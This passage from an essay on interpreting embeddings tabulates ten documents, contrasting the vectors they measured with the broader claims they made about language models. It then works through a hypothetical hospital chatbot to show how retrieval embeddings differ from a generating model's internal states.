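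The reasoning is extra text that the encoder still has to compress into the vector. *O1 Embedder* (2025), which also has a retrieval model generate reasoning first, notes that most embedding models learn to tell texts apart and that their use of reasoning is largely unexplored. So it would be a mistake to assume that Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B can do everything Llama-3.1-8B can just because they started with the same weights.

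### What ten documents measured and concluded

The table compares the evidence in ten documents with their conclusions. A search for "Generative Interpretation" with "embeddings distance contract meaning" found the legal critique. A search for sentence embedding similarity as evidence of how language models represent legal meaning found the flood study and *Prompting from the bench*. Searches that combined the title of Alvarado's essay with "GloVe embeddings transformer" or with "learned" embeddings found the textbook and the e-flux essay. The other documents are known examples that bear on the question.

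| Document | What it measured or described | What it drew conclusions about |
|---|---|---|
| Alvarado | Ready-made word vectors | What language models know |
| *Deep Learning and Large Language Models* | Word embeddings, no measurement | What language models are |
| e-flux | Word embeddings, no measurement | How language models represent language |
| Arbel and Hoffman, on "flood" | Distances between sentence embeddings | Language models as a guide to meaning |
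| Grimmelman and colleagues | Next-word probabilities and answers, plus the flood distances | Reliability of language models |
| *Prompting from the bench* | Language models' answers | Language models |
| Schramowski and colleagues | Sentence embeddings from SBERT | Language models such as BERT |
| Hämmerl and colleagues | Averaged token vectors and retrained encoders, reported separately | Multilingual language models |
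| Park and colleagues | Sentence embeddings | Sentence embeddings |
| Wang and colleagues | Averages of hidden states | A language model's internal state |

This sample can't be used to estimate how common the confusion is, because the searches looked for cases of it. An estimate would require a random sample of papers, coded in the same way. The table does show where to look for the confusion, since Arbel and Hoffman, like Schramowski and colleagues, identify their vectors correctly in a footnote or caption but make the broader claim in the main text or title.

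### Four questions to ask about a claim

Most of these cases become clear once we know which vector someone measured, whether the system computed it before or after receiving the question, what uses it, and what the system's training rewarded.

A method's name doesn't always show what its vectors represent. The vector in *Ethics2vec* (Bontempi, 2025), for example, doesn't represent a text, so criticisms of pooling don't apply to it. For a self-driving car that decides whether to brake, the vector has two numbers, which describe how the rates of correct and needless braking change as the car's threshold for braking shifts. From these, one can estimate how the car weighs a collision against an unnecessary stop.

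Suppose a hospital's chatbot uses Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B to find the relevant rule and Llama-3.1-8B to answer the question. Someone might claim that the chatbot will overlook the patient's consent because embeddings lose words like "unless".

| Question | Search | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which vector? | One average of fourteen token states | Keys and values of fourteen tokens in 32 layers |
| Before or after the question? | Before | Before, but attention selects from them afterwards |
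| Read by what? | A cosine with the question's vector | Attention heads, then later layers |
| Trained for what? | Ranking the right document first | Predicting the next token |

The claim is plausible for the search. If the hospital's files also contain an old version of the rule without the exception, the two versions probably have similar vectors, and the search may return the wrong one. The chatbot would then overlook the patient's consent because the text it received didn't mention consent.

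If the search returns the current rule, the chatbot reads the rule's words, and the encoder's vector is no longer used. To test whether the model uses the exception, we can tell it that the patient has agreed and ask whether a nurse may inform the brother, once with the full rule and once with the last four words deleted. If the answer changes from yes to no, the model used the exception. If it answers no both times, it failed to apply the exception, but we would have to examine its attention and later layers to find out why.
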